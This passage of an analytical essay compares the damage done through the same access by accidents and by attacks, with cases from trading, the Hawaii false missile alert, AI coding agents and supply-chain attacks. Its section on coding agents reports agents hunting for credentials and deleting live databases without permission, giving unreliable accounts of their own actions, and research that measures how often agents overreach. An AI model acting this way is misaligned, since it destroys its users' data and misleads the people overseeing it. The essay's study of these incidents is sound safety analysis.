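Firms had a commercial reason to leave checks out, because each check delays an order and fast traders compete over fractions of a second. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports more than 30 interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges and others in the business. To save time, most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which did not stop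 every mistaken order.

The delay could be very small. FTEN claimed in its advertising that its product took less than 0.2 milliseconds on average to check an order and translate messages between the trader and the exchange. Even that delay might matter to the fastest traders, but it probably wouldn't matter much for small investors' orders like the 212 that Knight received.

The interviews also provide evidence beyond famous disasters, which may be unusual. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading for themselves and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control program. The sample is small, but it suggests that such errors were common and that most did far less damage than Knight's. The Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in their causes. It did not compare the controls at each firm closely enough to show why the other errors did less damage,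 so luck may have been part of the reason.

It suggested several controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including limits on the number of orders in a given period, limits on positions and losses, and a switch to stop all trading. But adding controls can introduce errors too. One firm responded to an out-of-control program by adding checks before its trades, and a bug in that repair caused a second incident.

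One exchange told the researchers that it could detect a runaway program that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly. A limit on the firm's total position would eventually stop the slow program too. However, a trader who knew all the limits could stay just below them, which Power Peg could not do.

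## Emergency alerts sent to a whole state or county

Only agencies authorised by the federal government can send alerts through the American public warning system, much as only members can place orders on a stock exchange. Once an agency sends an alert, nobody else checks whether it is true. On 13 January 2018, this allowed one officer in Hawaii who had misunderstood a drill to tell the whole state that a missile was on its way.

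### From an agency to the public

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the central system, called IPAWS. A state or county emergency office writes an alert in its own software and sends it to IPAWS. IPAWS then sends it mainly to two groups: mobile phone companies, which broadcast it to phones in the chosen area, and radio, television, cable and satellite services.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the companies on both routes, and its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) explains how those companies decide where an alert goes. Each broadcast alert carries a code for a state, a county or part of a county. A station programs its equipment to repeat only alerts with certain codes, usually those for the places where its audience lives. Stations also pick up alerts from one another, so an alert can pass along a chain of stations. Phone companies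 receive the coordinates of the target area. They must send the alert to all of that area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, although the rule is looser for older networks, older phones and phones with location services turned off.

The rules were less precise at the time of the Hawaii alert. When phone alerts began in 2012, companies generally only had to keep them within the affected county or counties, according to *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018). The limit of a tenth of a mile was due to take effect in November 2019.

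All these rules concern how accurately a company delivers an alert to the area the sender has chosen. FEMA limits the sender earlier, when it authorises an agency to alert a particular area and to send particular kinds of alert. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the record of an April 2018 hearing in Honolulu, Antwane Johnson of FEMA testified that agencies send messages to people "in their geographic jurisdiction". More than 1,000 agencies could send alerts by the time of the hearing.

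An agency's jurisdiction therefore limits how many people its errors can affect. The kinds of alert it may send limit how much an error can harm each person, since a false missile warning does much more harm than a false notice of a planned power cut.

### A drill that one officer took for an attack

In late 2017 Hawaii was preparing for a possible North Korean missile, and the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had its warning officers rehearse the alert. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the report of the state's inquiry, counted 26 successful drills before the one that went wrong.

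The next drill took place as the night shift handed over to the day shift. Hawaii depends on the federal government and the military to report a missile, so the night supervisor telephoned the watch room, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle was the text of a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, an account of the FCC's preliminary findings. The day supervisor had assumed that the night shift would run the drill, and was not in the room.

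One day-shift officer thought the attack was real. The menu in his alerting program had two similar items, a test alert that went only to the agency and a real one that went to the public. He chose the real one and clicked yes when the program asked him to confirm. At 8:07 a.m. phones across the state displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Television and radio stations carried it too.

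State officials at first blamed this on a mistaken menu selection, but the officer said in an interview published by WSOC-TV that he had been "100 percent sure" the attack was real. The FCC's investigators could not interview him and at first declined to judge whether he had believed this, but their final report accepted that he had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

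The right remedy depends on his state of mind. The program used the same prompts for tests and real alerts, and Oliveira recommended a confirmation box with an explicit question about sending a real missile alert. That would help someone who had picked the wrong menu item, but not someone convinced that a missile was coming, who would have clicked yes.

### Thirty-eight minutes to a correction

The agency learned of the mistake almost immediately, because the alert arrived on its own staff's phones. By 8:09 someone was telling the counties that there was no missile. At 8:12 a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert. He didn't respond, so another colleague took his mouse and canceled it.

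The cancellation went out at 8:13. It kept the alert from phones that had not yet received it, such as those that had been switched off, but sent no message to people who had already read the warning.

The agency had no message ready for a false alarm. Its planners had noticed that the missile checklist needed an "all clear", and Oliveira concluded that writing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay. The agency posted a correction on Twitter at 8:20, but staff wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA before choosing a code for a second alert. An official tried to call FEMA at 8:26 and got through at 8:30. The correction appeared on phones and television screens at 8:45.

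Knight Capital's staff spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the fault. Hawaii's staff knew within minutes what had happened and what to tell people, but they had not prepared a quick way to do it.

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the alert affected more than a million and a half people (Maui Now, *FCC*, 2018). As a rough estimate, if 1.5 million people had believed the alert for all 38 minutes, they would have spent a total of 950,000 hours in fear. A correction sent with the cancellation at 8:13 would have cut that to 150,000 hours.

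Both totals are too high, because some phones never received the alert and many people heard the truth earlier from the news or social media. But even if everyone had read the agency's tweet as soon as it appeared, more than half the fear would still have come after 8:13.

Much of what officials said about the public's reaction was anecdotal. At the Honolulu hearing, Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled pictures of a father placing his child in a storm drain. She also said sirens had sounded at Pearl Harbor and workers had driven off the base. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony at the same hearing, FCC official McGinnis (2018) spoke of "widespread panic" but gave no measure of it.

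The effects on the telephone system are better documented. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), many 911 calls did not connect, and calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's small staff. The false alert therefore probably made that morning more dangerous for people with real emergencies. A single mistaken message to one household could not have done this harm, and the sum above does not include it.

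### Relays that cannot refuse

The officer worked at one computer in a former bunker in Honolulu. He had permission to use one alerting program, but through it he could put a message on phones and television screens throughout the state, because the phone companies and most broadcasters passed on what he sent.

McGinnis testified that most broadcasters, and all four nationwide phone companies operating in Hawaii, received the alert within seconds and retransmitted it. The system's design gave none of them discretion to question whether an alert was a mistake. She said that, technically, this was exactly how it was supposed to work.

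Some broadcasters did not relay the alert because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, not because they doubted it. McGinnis said this was being corrected, so the next alert, true or false, should reach more people.

That is probably the right repair. A radio station cannot find out whether a missile is in the air, and if every station and phone company had to verify an alert before relaying it, a real warning might come too late. Because they relay alerts without verifying them, any check on whether an alert is true has to happen before it leaves the agency, much as Knight needed a check between its router and the market.

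Pacific Command could tell that there was no missile, but alerts did not have to pass through it. Its operations centre could not receive the alert because its equipment did not accept ordinary text messages. At 8:10, three minutes after the alert went to the public, the head of Hawaii's emergency agency, Major General Arthur Logan, contacted the command to confirm that there had been no launch.

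In June 2026 the FCC proposed requiring every alert to be authenticated before companies transmit it. Authentication establishes who sent an alert, so it could stop an impostor from using the system. It would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, because a real officer of an authorised agency sent it.

### The officer and his colleagues

Other warning officers in the room heard the same recording and understood that it was a drill. If any of them had been running the alerting program, the test message would presumably have gone to the agency and nobody outside would have noticed. Whether a false alert went out therefore depended heavily on who had the job that morning.

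The comparison is slightly imperfect because the officer said he had not heard the whole message. He told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (*‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert*) that someone had interrupted the loudspeaker by picking up a telephone receiver. Oliveira reported that everyone else had clearly heard "exercise" at the start and end of the message. The accounts could both be true if the others were nearer the telephone or paying closer attention. On either account, he was the only person in the room who believed the attack was real.

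Oliveira wrote that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before and that colleagues had worried about his work for over ten years. Civil Beat's *Hawaii fires man who sent out false missile alert, top administrator resigns* (2018) reports that the earlier mistakes happened during a fire test and a tsunami test, and that no alert reached the public either time. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser adds that colleagues corrected him on the spot.

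The same officer misunderstood a drill three times, and he did public damage only when his misunderstanding went straight into a statewide alert. This fits the claim about access, but Oliveira's report does not say what he was doing during the first two drills. He may have had no means of sending an alert, or he may have had the program open while a colleague spoke up in time. The officer also denies the whole history, calling it "unfair and totally false". At most, the episodes suggest that confusing a drill with an emergency usually does no harm if somebody can intervene before the public hears about it.

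The sender thought people were about to die and, as he had been trained to do, tried to give them as much time as possible to find shelter. His good intentions did not reduce the harm, because people would have read the same message on their phones if he had meant to frighten them.

His goals might have mattered more after the alert went out. Someone who meant harm could have kept colleagues away from the computer or sent a second alert to contradict the correction. But even without sabotage, the agency left the public uninformed for 38 minutes because it had not prepared a correction.

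### How far a mistaken alert spreads

The Hawaii alert covered the whole state, which was the agency's entire jurisdiction. This alone does not show that jurisdiction determined how far the error spread, since anyone warning Hawaii of a missile would want to reach everyone there. Two later alerts, which went wrong for other reasons, are more informative.

On 12 January 2020, people across the Canadian province of Ontario received a false warning about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto. An officer who meant to test the system had sent a live alert. Unlike the Hawaii officer, who sent his alert deliberately because of a false belief, the Ontario officer did not intend to warn anybody. Both messages still went to everyone the sender's office could reach, which in Ontario included people many hundreds of kilometres from the power station.

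The Los Angeles alert of 9 January 2025 warned of a real danger but went to the wrong area. During that month's wildfires, officials sent an evacuation warning meant for a small area, and it went to phones across Los Angeles County, home to about ten million people. The FCC's limit of a tenth of a mile does not protect against this kind of error if the alert already contains the wrong area when it leaves the agency.

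Of the three cases, Los Angeles is the strongest evidence that an office's jurisdiction sets how far a mistaken alert spreads, because the alert was meant for a much smaller area but went to the whole county. An office authorised to alert only one town could have made the same mistake and disturbed only that town. An office's formal rank is a poor guide to how many people it can alarm. The county office in Los Angeles can alarm more than six times as many people as the state office in Hawaii.

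Jurisdiction sets only an approximate outer limit on how far a mistaken alert spreads. The FCC acknowledges that the exceptions for older equipment often cause alerts to arrive in the wrong places, so some mistaken alerts will reach people outside the jurisdiction. Many others must stop well inside it, because the sender picked a small area and the system kept the alert within it.

It is hard to know how many states and counties send false alerts. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner, told the Honolulu hearing that Polk County in Iowa and Riverside County in California had also had false alerts within the past year. One alert told people to shelter where they were, and the other ordered an unnecessary evacuation. Rosenworcel had found both in news reports, because the FCC had no system for recording false alerts. Hanabusa replied that the congressman from Riverside had never mentioned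 one.

### Two approvals, and the minutes they use

No rule in Hawaii required a second person to approve a missile alert. McGinnis argued that one would have prevented the false alarm, since the officer who sent it was the only person who thought the attack was real. This is about as convincing as a claim about what would have happened can be, because the people who could have been asked were in the same room and already knew the officer was wrong. The agency adopted a two-person rule within days, and the FCC later recommended one for every alert of comparable importance.

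The argument for letting one person send the alert is that there is little time before a missile hits. A North Korean missile would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Pacific Command would notify the state about five minutes after launch, leaving roughly 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public. The state advised people to move to a stronger building only if they could reach one within a few minutes, so a short delay in the alert could keep some people from getting there.

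If a second officer is already in the room and needs 30 seconds to check the message, the rule takes about 3 or 4 per cent of the warning time, which seems reasonable. If the second person has to be found, the delay could be much longer. Both supervisors were in the hallway that morning, and Toby Clairmont, who had just resigned as the agency's executive officer, told Civil Beat that it was about 25 per cent short of staff. If only one qualified person is on duty, a two-person rule could prevent a real warning altogether.

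The number of drills strengthens the case for a second approval. In December 2017 the agency told each shift to practice the missile checklist at least twice a week, or about 100 times a year. In the January drill, only the choice of one line on a menu separated the rehearsal from a real alert, which the state has never needed. One false alarm after 26 successful drills isn't enough to calculate an error rate, but with drills this frequent, even a rare mistake would eventually happen.

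Rehearsing on a separate computer would remove some of this risk without delaying real warnings. It might well have prevented the Ontario alert, whose sender was trying to run a test, but probably not Hawaii's, because an officer who believed the attack was real would have gone to the computer that could warn people.

A second approval also doesn't catch an error that both people make. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", two officers might both have approved the alert. A separate source of information would be a stronger check. Pacific Command has since added the Hawaii agency to the secure conference call on which it confirms missile launches. The agency now hears of a launch from FEMA and the military at almost the same time, so comparing the two reports should take little time.

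Schatz wanted to go further and give the federal government the main responsibility for missile warnings, arguing that the people who know first should tell everyone else. An office with direct access to the military's information would be less likely to mistake a drill for an attack. But it would cover the whole country, so if it did make that mistake, the false alert could reach every state.

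## AI coding agents holding keys to live systems

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's live database with a credential it had found in a file while working on something else. Nobody had meant the agent to use that credential, whereas Knight's router and the Hawaii officer did damage with access people had deliberately given them.

A *coding agent* is a program that lets a language model work on a software project largely by itself. The model reads files, runs commands and sends requests to outside services, using the result of each step to choose the next. Many services accept an *access token*, a long string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The service carries out any request the token permits, generally without checking who or what sent it, so anyone who finds the token can usually use it.

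### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company, and on 24 April it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

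The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further, and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. This required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job.

Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation that Railway offered to programs, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request containing the token and the identifier of a volume that held the live data, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

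The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer eventually got all of the data back. He explained that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps off-site backups in case of disasters. The lasting loss therefore seems to have been small, and most of the harm came from the disruption before the data was recovered.

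Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but a delay would have helped. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could still undo the deletion. Requests from programs erased the volume immediately. Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with the same delay he could probably have undone the deletion before most of his customers noticed. Railway has since added the delay to requests from programs.

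Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its earlier output whether or not that explanation is accurate. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess, which it had broken. It also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but that rule, as worded, did not cover deleting a volume, which is not a git command.

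The evidence for the request itself is much better, since Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce it.

### The token or the agent

One view is that the token's scope determined the damage. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the request like one from any script, and a person sending the same request would have deleted the same data.

In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), another Railway customer, reports a similar accident 11 days earlier. While trying to repair a database that would not start, the customer used the same command and deleted the wrong volume of two, losing the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. That may have been too pessimistic, since Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, but the thread does not show whether the earlier customer got anything back. The case shows that the command was dangerous before PocketOS's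 agent used it, but it is not a clean comparison between a person and a machine, because the customer neither mentions an AI agent nor rules one out.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane says that every Railway token had full rights and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens he describes are limited by where they work, for example to one project or one environment. A token that worked only in staging would have protected the live database. But the domains Crane was managing probably belonged to the live service, and a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. Under the principle of least privilege, Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

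Some people blamed PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could read it. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one Railway user wrote that customers should be fine if they did not keep such a key "in a random file". Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do.

The other view is that the agent's initiative mattered. A simple script would have stopped at the credential mismatch, printed an error message and left the token in its file. Abdelwahab partly agrees with this view too, pointing out that nobody told the agent to delete anything, although Railway has an interest in stressing this.

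Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Its system card for Opus 4.6, which reports its safety tests, describes an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, though not enough to affect its release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. According to The American Bazaar, the model in one case used somebody else's token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. These reports don't prove what happened at PocketOS, but they make the search for a token look less unusual.

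Both views can be right, because they hold different things fixed. Once the agent had the token, its intelligence and goals made little difference, since anyone with the token could have deleted the database with one request. But a simple script with access to the same files at the start of the job would not have turned that into access to the live database, as the agent did. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had authority over the database from the beginning, because it could read the file containing the token, even though nobody had given it permission.

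This is a difficulty for the claim about actors. An agent that looks for credentials when it gets stuck can extend its own reach, depending on what it finds. Its initiative can therefore affect how bad an accident gets as well as how likely it is, so the possible damage may not depend on the token alone.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the investor and entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. The freeze had not removed the agent's ability to change the live database.

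Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", in a statement that NDTV reproduced. Over the weekend Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which limits what the agent can reach regardless of its judgment.

This agent also explained itself, saying it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It had also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack criticised him for believing it, since Masad said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. If the agent was wrong about something so easy to check, there is little reason to trust its account of its own motives.

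The Amazon case is smaller and more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let an AI coding agent called Kiro fix a problem unsupervised. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. It had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes. The newspaper relied on four sources, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. One of them, a senior employee, called two recent outages linked to AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

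Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. By Amazon's account, the interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS.

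Amazon has an interest in blaming the permissions rather than Kiro. It sells Kiro by subscription and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, its leadership had set a target of 80 per cent weekly use. Its reply may still be accurate, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But Amazon does not say what Kiro did, or whether an engineer with that role would have tried to solve the problem by deleting it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which would help whether the fault lay with the permissions or with Kiro.

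An earlier AWS outage is better evidence for the claim about access. In October 2025, a 15-hour outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The two outages lasted about equally long, but ordinary automation did far more damage than the AI agent, probably because it failed in a part of AWS that many other services depended on.

### How often agents use more access than they need

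Nobody reports the thousands of times an agent meets a credential mismatch and asks for help. Several research teams have therefore tested agents on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, and counted how often the agents used more access than the task required.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to PocketOS. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, a model could choose among six tools, three with modest rights and three with broader ones. Two models had checked that every tool could do the job, and human reviewers then checked this too. One of those two models was also among those tested. When a model tried one of the tools with modest rights, the researchers returned a temporary fault unrelated to the tool's rights, such as a connection error.

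Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, and three did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Models did this much more often after a more modest tool had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. This resembles the PocketOS agent's response to a credential mismatch, although that agent had to search for its token, while the researchers openly offered the models the powerful tools.

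Two small models had the worst results, at 64.9 and 55.9 per cent. So more capable models do not necessarily overreach more often, even though finding and using the token at PocketOS took some ability.

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied requests for private data, such as asking a banking agent for an account balance. For each of 720 requests, they worked out the smallest set of tools that would answer it and counted any other tools the model called. All seven models made unnecessary calls, about 0.7 per request on average. The models did almost perfectly on precise requests, but on vague ones they called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary.

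The researchers suggest that the models act as if leaving out a needed tool were worse than calling an unnecessary one. Suppose that an omission costs *r* times as much as an unnecessary call, and that a tool has probability *p* of being needed. Calling it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *rp*. Calling it is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

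If omitting a needed call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the model should call any tool with more than a 10 per cent chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many tools have at least that chance. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to interpret the results, and do not claim to have shown that models calculate like this. Their standard for which calls are needed is also strict, since someone who asks for a balance may be glad to see recent transactions as well.

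Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *FORTIS*. They gave ten models a choice of *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of task, and then a choice of tools for carrying out a given skill. The models chose a broader skill than necessary in roughly 35 to 50 per cent of 600 requests. In 43.8 to 61.2 per cent of another 1,543 requests, they picked at least one tool outside the smallest sufficient set. But the researchers had deliberately made the broader options more convenient. They also didn't tell the models to use as little access as possible or show them which options were more powerful.

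The previous three studies measured choices from a menu, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let four real agent products work on files in isolated test systems, with several models in each product. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a messy folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of live credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the agents did something outside the task in 0.2 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and model.

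How often an agent overstepped depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues. The prompt's wording also made a difference. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, one model in Claude Code overstepped 17.1 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't spell out what the user had agreed to, and never when it did.

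In a follow-up, *SNARE*, an overlapping team (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the four products with five models each and found overreach in 19.51 per cent of the 10,000 runs. As in the earlier study, the product explained more of the variation than the model did, 56 per cent against 21, and particular combinations of the two explained the rest. But OpenHands, the most restrained product in the earlier study, was now the worst, averaging 36 per cent. The follow-up used a broader definition of overreach that counted any unrequested file, and its software spent more of the runs on the kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble. The team warns that its figures show how often it could provoke overreach, not how often overreach happens in normal use.

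Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in four of the five studies, and its results show how much the measured rate depends on the test:

| Test | Share of cases in which Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the task |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, tools with temporary faults | Under 10% |
| Li and colleagues, choice of skill | 40.3% |
| Li and colleagues, choice of tools | 56.0% |
| Qu and colleagues, fixed scenarios | 1.1% in OpenHands, 27.7% in Claude Code |
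| Qu and colleagues, scenarios chosen to provoke overreach | 42.8% in OpenHands, 19.6% in Claude Code |

None of these figures is a good estimate of how often agents overreach at work. But the studies agree that agents overreach on ordinary tasks and that the rate varies greatly between systems with the same tools. This variation is evidence against a strong form of the claim about actors, at least for how often accidents happen. None of the studies measured how much damage the extra access would have caused.

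The product's large effect is harder to interpret because the product affects both the model's access, by determining which commands run without approval, and its behaviour, through the instructions it supplies.

Models can also improve. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from the company's test of destructive actions in live systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 0.8 per cent. This thirtyfold drop is hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic was testing its own models.

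### What users allow

How much an agent can reach also depends on its users, who tend to grant broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in June 2026, almost half of the people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Five per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed it to run programs in languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

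Users refused only 3 per cent of Claude Code's individual permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. Nearly all the requests may have been reasonable, or people may have stopped reading them. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automatic screening of commands the default, so it had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective.

Crane might not have caught the PocketOS deletion even if a prompt had shown him the request and he had read it carefully. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so he could not have seen from it that the volume held his live data.

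## Similar access, different actors

Nobody in the cases so far was trying to do damage, so those cases cannot show that intelligence and goals make little difference. The accidents also became famous largely because of the damage they did.

A study of only large accidents leaves out malicious acts and most poorly connected access points. Access will then seem to explain all of the damage, whether or not it does.

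The record of attacks is skewed too, because everyone notices an attack that destroys data, but spying that nobody detects goes unrecorded. Attackers also prefer well-connected access points, whereas mistakes can happen anywhere.

A fair test compares different actors with about the same access. The closest real cases are two attacks that, like the CrowdStrike outage, reached their victims through updates from a trusted supplier.

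### Two attacks through trusted updates

In June 2017 attackers took over the servers that sent out updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small family-run company in Kyiv. Nearly everyone who filed taxes or did business in Ukraine used the program, according to an account that ISSP republished. The attackers used the servers to deliver NotPetya, a program that made a computer's files unreadable and displayed a demand for a $300 ransom. In a demonstration that Fortune (2017) described, NotPetya spread from one machine across a network within minutes.

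Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, but Russia denied responsibility. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But NotPetya also closed ports worldwide by disabling the Danish shipping company Maersk, and it hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. If the Russian military was responsible, Rosneft was presumably not a target, so some of the damage from this deliberate attack was probably accidental.

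The second attack went through SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019. From March to June 2020, the intruders sent out Orion updates containing a hidden way into customers' networks, according to SecurityWeek.

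SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received one of these updates. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that many either did not install it or ran it on isolated networks that the intruders could not contact. The US government eventually identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders had pursued, or about 0.6 per cent of the customers who received an update. SolarWinds's own estimate was fewer than 100 customers.

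### Comparing the three updates

The figures for reach measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three cases. Microsoft's figure for CrowdStrike is 8.5 million devices. The figure for SolarWinds is 18,000 customers, some of which may have had thousands of computers. The best figure for NotPetya covers a single victim, Maersk, which had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018).

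The two incidents differ more clearly in how reversible the damage was. The machines that CrowdStrike's file crashed still held their owners' documents, and deleting the file got the machines working again. NotPetya's victims needed copies of their data that the attack had not touched. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), which quotes an article in Wired, reports that Maersk's recovery depended on a backup in its Ghana office. The connection there was too slow to send the data to Britain, and none of the staff had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to London.

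After SolarWinds, the victims could remove the intruders and rebuild their systems, but they could not make the intruders forget what they had read.

The two incidents differed most in how long they took to stop. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes because crashing computers are obvious. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*, which is about 5,000 times as long. Much of that difference must come from the intruders' goals, since spies have good reason not to disturb the computers they are reading.

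Estimates of the money lost are hard to compare. Boing Boing puts NotPetya's worldwide cost at $10 billion, but an early tally of companies' losses came to only about $1.2 billion. Parametrix's $5.4 billion for the CrowdStrike outage is a modeled estimate that covers only large American companies. A money figure for SolarWinds would leave out most of the harm, because stolen government information is hard to price.

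The cost per machine is more useful, though it can only be calculated roughly. Maersk put its costs at up to $300 million. If "tens of thousands" of machines means 20,000 to 90,000, that is $3,300 to $15,000 per machine. Dividing Parametrix's estimate by 8.5 million devices gives about $635. This is too low, because it divides the losses of some American companies by the number of devices that crashed worldwide. But the outage would have had to cost about $28 billion worldwide to match even the lower figure for Maersk.

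Maersk was one of the worst-hit victims, so the average for NotPetya may have been much lower. Still, the calculation suggests that the attack did considerably more harm per machine than the accident.

Part of this difference comes from access, because the attackers could put new program code in their updates, while CrowdStrike's file contained only patterns to match. CrowdStrike says the part of its sensor that reads these patterns can't reserve memory or do general arithmetic. Even if an attacker had controlled the value that the faulty code read, the sensor could only have compared that value with a piece of text.

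A better comparison for NotPetya would be an ordinary faulty update to M.E.Doc. Such an update might have stopped Ukrainian businesses from doing their accounts for a few days, or at worst crashed the computers that ran the program. Unlike NotPetya, it would very probably not have spread to computers without M.E.Doc. This comparison is hypothetical, but the access point is the same in both cases, and the attackers' skill and aims seem to have increased both the reach and the depth of the damage.

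### The ceiling

The damage in a particular case is some share of the access point's ceiling, the worst that any actor could do from there:

damage = ceiling × share of the ceiling realised

Access sets the maximum possible damage, and the actor affects how much of it occurs. If an accident causes a share *s* of that maximum, an attack from the same point can do at most 1/*s* times as much damage as the accident. For example, if an accident does half the maximum damage, an attack can be at most twice as bad.

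We can judge these shares only roughly. The Hawaii officer sent one of the most frightening messages possible to everyone his office could reach, so an enemy at the same computer could have done little more with a single alert.

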